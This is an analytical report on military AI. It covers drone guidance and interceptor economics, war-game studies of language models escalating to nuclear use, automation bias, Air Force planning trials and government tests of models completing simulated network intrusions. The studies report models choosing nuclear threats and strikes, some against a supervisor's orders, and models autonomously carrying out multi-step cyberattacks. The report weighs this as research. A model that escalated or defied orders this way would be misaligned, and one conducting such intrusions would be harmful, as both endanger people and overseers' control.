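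Terminal guidance is software that takes over in those seconds and follows a marked target in the camera image. Scharre watched this "autonomous last mile" on a test range in 2024. The TFL-1, a later commercial module, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 14 to 18 seconds.

The first ten test launches of drones fitted with the TFL-1 module all hit their targets. The module's maker, The Fourth Law, told UNITED24 Media that it makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds 10 percent to the price of a drone. Ten launches are a small sample, and the company has a commercial interest in its claims about effectiveness and price.

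### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most detailed public count of results for drones without guidance comes from one team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months as a volunteer in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. His team hit the intended target in 43 percent of sorties, and enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 percent. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming.

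Of every 100 sorties, jamming stopped 31, and 43 of the other 69 hit, or 62 percent. As a rough estimate, if guidance saved every jammed drone and those drones hit as often as the rest, the team's overall hit rate would rise from 43 to 62 percent.

Other estimates of the gain are larger. A study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Much of that difference comes from the low starting rate. An unnamed Ukrainian official said in 2024 that piloted drones hit their targets 30–50 percent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Jamming varies along the front, so these figures could all be right for different places.

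The expected cost per hit is the price divided by the hit rate, since a weapon that hits half the time needs an average of two shots per hit. The table uses Jajcay's $500 for a sortie, The Fourth Law's extra 10 percent, and the midpoint of each CSIS range.

| Case | Hit rate | Price | Expected cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajcay's team, no guidance | 43% | $500 | $1,163 |
| Jajcay's team, if guidance defeated all enemy jamming | 62% | $550 | $887 |
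| CSIS, no guidance | 15% | $500 | $3,333 |
| CSIS, with guidance | 75% | $550 | $733 |

Guidance pays for itself in both cases, saving about a quarter of the cost in one and more than three-quarters in the other. An army that rarely faces jamming would gain much less from it than Ukraine does.

In September 2026 Ukraine tested seven companies' guidance systems under the same conditions. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a system had to hit the target in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven passed, according to *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A drone that hits only half the time would pass such a test half the time, so the result shows that several firms have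 working products but not how reliable those products are. The ministry does not mention any jamming in its description of the test.

Some soldiers and engineers are less impressed. A Ukrainian soldier told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs a technology company, said Russia had done better with a simpler solution, a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. But the cable can snag, and Jajcay reports that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubles a drone's price.

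Ukraine is nevertheless using more AI guidance. The ministry says AI-guided hits rose tenfold in 2026, though it does not give the starting number. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones were the first to get AI guidance on a large scale, in 2025, followed in 2026 by winged drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. One of these, the Hornet, can fly more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI.

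The overall results do not yet show a large improvement in accuracy. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, flew 435,700 strike missions between September and November 2026 and hit 188,145 targets, according to UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). That is 43 hits per 100 missions, the same as Jajcay's rate nearly two years earlier. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because the missions involved many types of drone and several missions may have attacked the same target. Russian defences have also changed, so guidance may have kept the rate from falling.

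### How many drones, and how many losses

Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Ukraine made 4 million drones of all types in 2025 and aimed for 7 million in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, estimates that Ukraine produced nearly 3 million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia about 2 million. Mediafax's *Bilanțul Kievului după atacurile cu drone din 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence procurement agency ordered 300 percent more drones in 2026 than in 2025.

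Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in June 2026 that drones caused over 90 percent of Russian losses (Oliynyk, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have struck over 800,000 Russian assets in 2026 so far*). His ministry's own figures suggest a lower share. It counted 27,072 Russians killed or wounded by drones that month (UA.News, 2026, *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000*), which is about 69 percent of the roughly 39,300 total Russian losses that Euromaidan Press (2026) reports for June. Most Ukrainian army estimates attribute only a quarter to a half of Russian losses directly to drones, according to Kyiv Post's *Syrsky*.

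The ministry's count depends on video. Crews upload their footage to DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and a state technology programme called Brave1 checks it. The checks make it hard to invent a hit, but the count favours drones over artillery because every drone carries a camera, unlike a shell. Crews also earn points for each hit, such as 12 for killing an infantryman and 8 for wounding one, which their units can exchange for equipment. Most of Jajcay's missions were against targets that another weapon had already struck. A video of the second strike shows a real hit, but the drone gets credit for damage that a mortar may have done.

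Hospital records avoid some of these problems. The Institute for the Study of War reported that one medical facility near Pokrovsk attributed 70 percent of injuries among Ukrainian soldiers and civilians to FPV attacks along roads. One hospital near a heavily attacked road cannot represent the whole front, and its records omit people who died before they reached it. But these are Ukrainian records of injuries from Russian drones, so nobody had a bonus to gain from them. Drones probably cause more than half of the casualties in this war, but the claim of 90 percent needs better evidence.

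### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spent on it. The usual example, as in Business Standard's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026), compares the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that costs about $20,000, with a Patriot interceptor missile. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives $3.9 million for the current Patriot interceptor, which makes the ratio 195 if one missile always stops the drone.

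Interceptors sometimes miss, so the defender's expected cost per kill is the price of one interceptor divided by the chance that one shot succeeds. The chances in this table are assumptions. The price of the Merops, an interceptor drone that Ukraine uses, is the upper limit given in a March 2026 article in Small Wars Journal.

| Interceptor | Price | Assumed chance per shot | Expected cost per kill | Ratio against a $20,000 Shahed |
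|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $3.9 million | 90% | $4.33 million | 217 |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | $1.03 million | 90% | $1.14 million | 57 |
| Merops | $20,000 | 80% | $25,000 | 1.25 |
| Merops | $20,000 | 50% | $40,000 | 2 |
| Merops | $20,000 | 25% | $80,000 | 4 |

Even an interceptor drone that usually misses costs about one-fiftieth as much per kill as a Patriot missile. But it has to reach the attacker in time, and a second shot is possible only if the first misses early enough.

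Published interception rates do not show how often a single interceptor hits, because defenders may fire more than one at each target. The United Arab Emirates reported stopping more than 90 percent of Iranian attacks. A defender could reach that rate with missiles that each have a 70 percent chance of hitting, since two fired at the same target would stop it 91 percent of the time. If the defender always fires two Patriot missiles, however, each kill costs $8.6 million.

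AI could make cheap interceptors more effective, because a person has little time to steer one drone into another. In a system that Ukraine tried in combat near Kharkiv, the operator picks a target on a screen and the drone flies to it, recognises it and homes in. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports that this automates 95 percent of the process. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that Ukrainian interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026 (UNN, *Next-generation interceptors*).

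The Patriot comparison seldom applies to the United States. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of American missile stocks in the 2026 war with Iran, finds that US forces rarely used Patriots against cheap drones, although the Gulf states may have done so in the first days. US and Gulf forces mostly used air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each, and guns on helicopters and aircraft.

### Why the stock can matter more than the price

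The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the damage that the interceptor prevents. If a Shahed is heading for a radar worth $50 million, a Patriot with a 90 percent chance of stopping it saves $45 million on average and costs $3.9 million, so firing is sensible even though the missile costs far more than the drone. If the drone is heading for an empty warehouse worth $200,000, the defender should let it through. CSIS considers firing a $1 million missile better than letting a drone hit its target, but not a long-term solution.

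The calculation changes again when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the defender has one Patriot left and expects a ballistic missile tomorrow that would do $100 million of damage if it got through. Saving the Patriot would prevent $90 million of damage on average, twice as much as using it to protect the radar today. The true cost of firing it today is therefore $90 million, regardless of its purchase price.

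The war with Iran came close to this situation. In its first four days, Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles. CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* cites a CSIS estimate that the United States began 2026 with about 2,300 Patriot interceptors and fired between 1,050 and 1,430 of them before the April ceasefire. Factories make about 600 a year, so 39 days of fighting used up 21 to 29 months of production. About half of production goes to allies, and a new order takes three and a half years on average to arrive.

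By late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that the United States had about 800 Patriots left, along with about 250 interceptors for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes (Korte, 2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed these figures (Army Times, 2026). In December, Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز* (2026) cited a New York Times report that US forces had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had fewer than 1,700 left. CSIS had excluded up to 400 older missiles, but including them would not make the two counts match. By either count, the United States fired more than two years' production of Patriots.

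More money cannot quickly fix the shortage of interceptors. The US Army awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion in July, but new production takes years. Reason (2026) reports that after a Russian air raid killed 22 people in June, President Zelensky told European allies that the shortage of Patriots was "no longer about financing". Israel was also reportedly rationing its best interceptors.

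CSIS judged in April that the United States had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran, partly because Iranian launches had fallen by more than 80 percent after a week. It considered a later war with China the main danger. Two months before the Iran war, General Randy George, then head of the US Army, warned that the shortage would last another five years, partly because of earlier transfers to Ukraine and the defence of Israel.

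Cheap interceptor drones would not have solved the central problem, because they cannot stop ballistic missiles. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for that. The drones could still help by shooting down Shaheds, so that commanders don't have to choose between using an interceptor missile to protect a radar now and saving it to protect a city later.

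### Whether machines have replaced soldiers

*Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) explains that Ukraine fights with drones partly because it has fewer people than Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's drone units are a small fraction of its army yet claim a significant share of Russian casualties. Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, said they killed or wounded 50,289 Russians between September and November 2026, while 82 of their own soldiers were killed.

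Those two numbers do not give a fair exchange rate, because the first includes the wounded, while the second leaves out both the wounded and the infantry who hold the ground in front of the drone crews. The second number does suggest that flying drones is much safer than most jobs at the front.

Brovdi also put the average cost of killing or wounding one Russian at $1,050. That is puzzlingly low, because his forces flew nearly nine strike missions for every Russian they hit, which works out to only about $120 per mission. He may have counted only the munitions used against soldiers, since many missions had other targets and some drones drop grenades and return. The $1,050 therefore probably does not cover crews' wages, training and failed flights.

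Better guidance reduces the labour needed for each hit. If a team of three spends 15 minutes on a sortie, the time Jajcay's team took in good conditions, each sortie takes 45 person-minutes. Each hit then takes about 105 person-minutes at a 43 percent hit rate and 60 at 75 percent. An army could use that gain to release pilots or to hit more targets.

Ukraine has chosen to hit more targets, and its drones made over 257,000 verified strikes in October 2026, nearly 2.5 times as many as in January. Cheaper strikes have increased the demand for pilots. Syrskyi said that since January Ukraine had recruited 12,500 more people into drone units than Russia had. Russia has created its own drone branch, and Forces News (2026) describes both armies as "piling money and manpower" into drone warfare.

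Other work has moved away from the front. About 500 Ukrainian companies build drones. Jajcay found that a quarter of the drones his team received could not take off because of a fault, so somebody had to repair them or strip them for parts. A basic course for drone pilots takes about five weeks, and becoming highly skilled takes months. These jobs require more technical skill than carrying a rifle, but many suit people who could not serve in the infantry.

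Drones seem to have changed what infantry do at the front. A Ukrainian officer told Reuters, according to UNIAN, that infantrymen often act as observers and leave the killing to drones. That may allow fewer soldiers to watch each kilometre of the front. But drones can see anything that moves in a zone up to 30 kilometres wide, which makes supplying those soldiers more dangerous. Near Pokrovsk in 2025, Russian drone attacks on a highway forced Ukrainians to carry supplies on foot.

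Ground robots can take over some of the journeys soldiers make to carry loads to forward positions. In a hypothetical example, six soldiers each carry 25 kilograms. A robot carrying the same 150 kilograms might need one person to steer it and another to maintain it, both well behind the front. The army saves the work of four people, but the larger benefit is that six soldiers no longer have to travel where drones can see them.

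Ukrainian units can buy ground robots with the points they earn for strikes. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces hunt both the robots and Ukrainian drone operators. A robot with a machine gun can help hold a position, because an attacker has to destroy it or go around it. It cannot dig a trench, treat a wounded soldier or clear its own jammed gun, so infantry would have to stay close enough to do these things.

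Ageing countries have a strong reason to want drones. South Korea has fewer young men to conscript each year, and its army conscripts serve for 18 months. If a drone pilot needs five months to become proficient, the army gets 13 months of skilled work before it has to train a replacement. An army that relies on drones would therefore be better served by a smaller force that serves for longer, but those soldiers are expensive to recruit. South Korea might still save on infantry, but the evidence from Ukraine comes from a long war along a mostly static front and may not apply to the first days of a Korean war.

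Longer-range autonomy will not soon replace the pilots either. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects armies to need operators for at least the medium term, because a drone that makes an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or its own side. Machines have reduced the number of people needed for a given strike, but there is little sign that they have reduced either army's total need for people. Figures on how many soldiers each army has in each job would settle this, but both armies have good reasons to keep them secret.

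### Artillery, weather and attrition

Jajcay would advise NATO armies not to buy FPV drones. He found that fewer than 10% of his team's missions achieved a precise strike that no other weapon could have made. A mortar crew can hit a target within five minutes, in fog or darkness, with shells that cost less than $100 each. A mortar costs less per hit than his team's drones if it needs fewer than 12 shells to hit a target, but he does not report how many it needed.

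Axe replies that AI has largely solved the jamming that frustrated Jajcay. Bad weather remains a problem because terminal guidance relies on a camera. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the drone forces hit 437 Russian soldiers on 13 November 2026, when Russia attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, down from 688 the day before. A single day proves little, but a 36 percent fall during an attack suggests that Russia's choice to attack in fog helped protect its soldiers.

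The share of losses caused by drones also reflects which weapons Ukraine had. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine made drones its main weapon after the United States stopped supplying artillery and other conventional arms in late 2023. With more shells, Ukraine might have caused more of those losses with artillery. The high share is therefore weak evidence that a well-supplied army should replace its artillery with drones.

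Heavy losses have not stopped Russia from attacking. Brovdi said that Ukrainian drones killed or disabled more Russians in December 2025 than Russia recruited that month, and called this a potential turning point (The Kyiv Independent). Eleven months later the assaults were continuing, with losses of 2,980 on a single day, according to *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026). *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (UNITED24 Media, 2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted a record 68,104 Russians killed or wounded that month. Some of the wounded return to duty, Russia can recruit more people, and Ukraine may overestimate the losses. Drones have made the losses from attacking extremely heavy, but the Russian government decides how many it will accept.

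Each side keeps countering the other's weapons. Jamming reduced the hit rates of piloted drones, and guidance and fibre-optic cables partly restored them. Ukraine built cheap interceptors to catch Shaheds, so Russia introduced jet-powered attack drones that fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour and fitted other drones with jammers. The FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range drones, suffered a "long and steep decline" in effectiveness before it began to recover, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*.

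Interception also raises the cost of attacking with cheap drones. Fried estimates in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* that defenders stop 70 to 90 percent of long-range attack drones. At $20,000 per drone, the attacker spends between $67,000 and $200,000 for each one that gets through, and each carries only a small warhead.

A drone's hit rate measured in spring may be out of date by autumn. An army at peace has no enemy jamming its drones, so it might not notice that a large stockpile had become obsolete. It would do better to pay for factories and programmers who can change a design quickly. But no factory can replace Patriot interceptors within the length of most wars, so an army that needs them has to buy them years in advance.

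## Experiments with war games, machine advice and automated cyberattack

Hit rates from the front in Ukraine depend on weather, jamming and crew as well as software. Experiments can hold these conditions fixed and change one thing at a time, but they are less realistic. Researchers cannot test a language model's advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have models play war games instead.

### The first games played by language models

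Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models govern eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. In each simulation, one model ran all eight nations. Each day it wrote brief reasoning for each nation and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models in three starting scenarios (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

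The researchers scored every action by its severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. No model's score fell significantly over the two weeks, whatever the starting scenario, and all the models tended to build up their armed forces. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 even when the simulation began in peace.

The score can mislead because it adds up many small actions. Fifteen displays of military strength, at 4 points each, count as much as one nuclear attack. In the simulations that began in peace, OpenAI's GPT-4 never used violence but averaged 9.8, while Meta's Llama-2 used both conventional and nuclear force and averaged 4.4. Counts of particular actions are more informative. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action from any starting point. GPT-3.5 took almost 600 actions in each two-week simulation that began in peace.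 Only 0.21 percent of them were nuclear, but that is an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation.

A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm was far more dangerous. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, or roughly 20 per simulation. Its output justifying one nuclear attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

No people played this game, so it can't show whether models escalate more than people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set rules for using force, including with a new AI weapon. After learning that the weapon had accidentally killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, they planned their response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the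 newer GPT-4o simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 games for each set-up.

The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire until fired upon.

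GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. The simulated advisers seldom disagreed with one another, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the teams' choices. This is a serious weakness if an army wants to replace its staff with a model, because a good staff includes people who object. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions.

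*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that a 2025 study of 12 later models found similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

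Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Claude escalated to tactical use in 86 percent of its appearances, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The 95 percent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every game in which a side reached the level of tactical use or higher, and the higher levels include threats. In one game, Claude's reasoning described a strategic threat as a way to apply pressure while staying "below actual nuclear use". King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the same percentage for threats. In the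 paper, 95 percent is also the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's rules turned into all-out war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's action with a more drastic one, and this happened at least once in 86 percent of games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* wrongly treats these accidents as the models' choices.

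Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's play substantially. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its appearances without a deadline and lost every one of those games against another model, but with a deadline it reached that level every time and won 75 percent of its games. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The games with deadlines included crises about the survival of a regime and fear of a first strike, while those without were about alliances and rising powers. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would be a better test of the deadline's effect.

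A last turn can also make a reckless move sensible in a game when it would not be in real life. Suppose a player is about to lose and a nuclear strike offers a 20 percent chance of winning. If every defeat counts the same, the player should strike, because losing a province is as bad as having the whole country destroyed. A real leader would value those outcomes very differently. Payne's models may have understood the game well, but their play may reveal little about how they would weigh millions of deaths.

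### Single decisions instead of long games

Nobody appears to have repeated Payne's tournament with new models, but later studies have tested the same kind of choice. The largest is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and other researchers at CSIS and the data company Scale AI. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in all.

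| Study | What the number measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Nuclear share of GPT-3.5's actions, starting in peace | 0.21% |
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-3.5's nuclear actions per simulation, starting in peace | 1.2 |
| Payne | Games in which a side reached the level of tactical use or higher | 95% |
| Payne | Games in which a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | 1 of 21 |
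| Jensen and colleagues | Answers to escalation scenarios choosing nuclear use | Under 2% for every model |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers to escalation scenarios choosing nuclear threats or use | 8–23%, depending on the model |

Part of the gap arises because the 2 percent is a share of decisions and the 95 percent is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one. To reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. The rest of the gap may come from Payne's broader definition of nuclear use, the pressure of playing against an opponent, or differences between the models.

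The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, the models selected a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect those countries' real policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

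Jensen and colleagues also found that the models gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of questions a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

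Multiple-choice questions restrict the answers a model can give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine several listed options or attach conditions to one. The study also has no human answers for comparison.

The language of a prompt can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models one decision at the end of a fictional crisis and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. But only one side had nuclear weapons, launching them won the game, and retaliation was impossible, so the result may reflect how the models play games more than what they would advise in a war.

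### Whether a real staff would get the same advice

These games are weak evidence of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real military staff. In a headquarters, a model might summarise reports or draft options for officers to rewrite. It would have different documents and instructions, and it would not be told to win by turn 12. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who says it remains uncertain how much the major powers are using AI advice in real military decisions.

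The models' answers also depend on how researchers ask. Several models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asked them directly, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. A commercial model might therefore be more cautious in a headquarters than in these experiments. A military version might not be, since the Pentagon has asked for models that seldom refuse. The contrast between GPT-4 and its untrained version shows how much a developer's training matters, although a model that refuses less may keep some of its other safety training.

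The inconsistency is more likely to carry over, because a model can also give different answers to the same question outside a game. An army can measure this cheaply with its own documents and instructions before it relies on the model.

Researchers also don't know why the models escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models learn from a literature on international relations that covers escalation more than de-escalation. Payne considers several explanations, including the models' lack of human fear and Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran another game between two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute and also regard the question as open. Without an answer, a developer that reduces escalation in one game cannot be confident that it has reduced it elsewhere.

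A model could contribute to a war without recommending one. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, worry that AI could amplify leaders' existing blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis. Testing this would require experiments on people who receive the advice. For example, researchers could give half of the expert teams in a study a model to consult, then compare their decisions with those of the other teams.

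### When people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement or other evidence should prevail. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

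People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some users trust AI too much. The study does not prove this, because Horowitz and Kahn did not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, and differences in education or confidence might explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, who risked nothing by being wrong.

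Following a machine is often sensible, even if it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a person correctly identifies 70 of 100 aircraft, a program correctly identifies 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. Someone who always follows the program corrects 27 of their own errors but gives up 7 correct answers, and so gets 90 right instead of 70. Training should aim to save some of those 7 without losing many of the 27, which is harder than teaching people to distrust the program. It also matters which aircraft are misidentified, because one of them might be an airliner.

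### Battle plans written by software

The US Air Force compared software with its own personnel in a series of trials called DASH. In the second trial, in 2025, both had to propose ways of attacking targets. The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without it, with about the same accuracy. A general told Breaking Defense that the software was about 400 times faster, but that for the foreseeable future people would have to check its plans because some would not work.

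Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One program's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time. At that rate, 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to check all 300, so the extra options help only if the software can also rank them well.

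Quality improved in the third trial, at least for the best program. Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 percent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best program's plans were valid. The table treats "less than a minute" as one minute, assumes that the best program was that fast, and adds an invented ten minutes for checking each plan.

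| | Time to write a plan | Share of valid plans | Writing time per valid plan | Writing and checking time per valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 minutes | 48% | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Best program | 1 minute | 97% | 1 minute | 11 minutes |

Checking reduces the software's advantage from almost 40 times to about 5 times. Much of the remaining advantage comes from quality, since people would waste half of their checking on plans that fail.

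However, the Air Force ran the trials and published the scores itself, and it has an interest in showing that its programme works. It also compared the best of several programs with typical human performance, which favours the software. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the scenario involved several armed services and was unlike those Air Force training usually covers. That may explain why people did so badly. Specialists in such operations might have scored much better. The result would be more convincing if outside judges scored the plans without knowing which came from machines.

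A valid plan can meet the limits on fuel and time and still direct an attack at the wrong target. The trials also had no enemy responding to the plans as one would in war. They are good evidence that software can do the arithmetic of planning quickly, which should free staff time, but much weaker evidence that an army using it would win more battles.

### Twenty hours of expert work

Skilled people's time is often the scarce input in a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to measure how much of this work AI can do. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps of the attack.

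In results published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this version also completed a second test, a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so.

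Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better by luck almost one time in five. The new result on the industrial system makes luck a less likely explanation, and so does a separate trend found by METR, a non-profit research group. According to Help Net Security, METR found that AI's software-engineering capability had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

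A small improvement in reliability can have a large effect on a long task. If all 32 steps of the attack were equally difficult and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3 percent of the time would complete the attack in 30 percent of attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 98.4 percent would double the completion rate to 60 percent. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrative.

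### What this does to the price of attack

At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, 20 hours of expert work cost $2,000. If an AI attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average, so AI is cheaper only if each attempt costs less than $600. At a 60 percent success rate, the limit rises to $1,200. The cost of an attempt includes computing and any human supervision. The comparison assumes that the expert would always succeed and that the attacker can keep trying.

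The number of experts may matter more than their wages. Suppose an army has 50 people who can do this work, each for 40 hours a week. They can carry out 100 attacks of this size a week on their own, or 600 if they instead supervise a model for two hours per attempt and 60 percent of the attempts succeed. Governments with few experts could gain even more, because they cannot quickly train or hire others.

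These calculations are too favourable to the attacker because the test network has no defenders. In a real company, security staff or monitoring software might notice the intrusion and shut it out, so a single failed attempt could end the operation. If the defender detects half of all failed attempts and then blocks the attacker permanently, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time on each attempt eventually gets through in 46 percent of cases, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time gets through in 75 percent. On an undefended network, either model would eventually succeed if the attacker kept trying.

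The tests also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, according to Help Net Security. They do not include choosing a valuable target or using what the attack achieves. A state that wanted to disable a power grid at the start of a war would also need to keep its access secret for months, and a 20-hour test cannot show whether a model could help with that.

Defenders can run the same models against their own networks, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of exposing at least one complete route through the network. The defender can then close that route before an enemy finds it. An attacker who tried ten times on a monitored network would run a much greater risk of being discovered.

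But after finding a route, the defender still has to repair the flaws and search again for routes that remain. Where repairs are slow, as they often are in power and water systems, cheaper searching may only produce a longer list of unrepaired flaws.

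## Case studies of who sets the terms, the state or the developer

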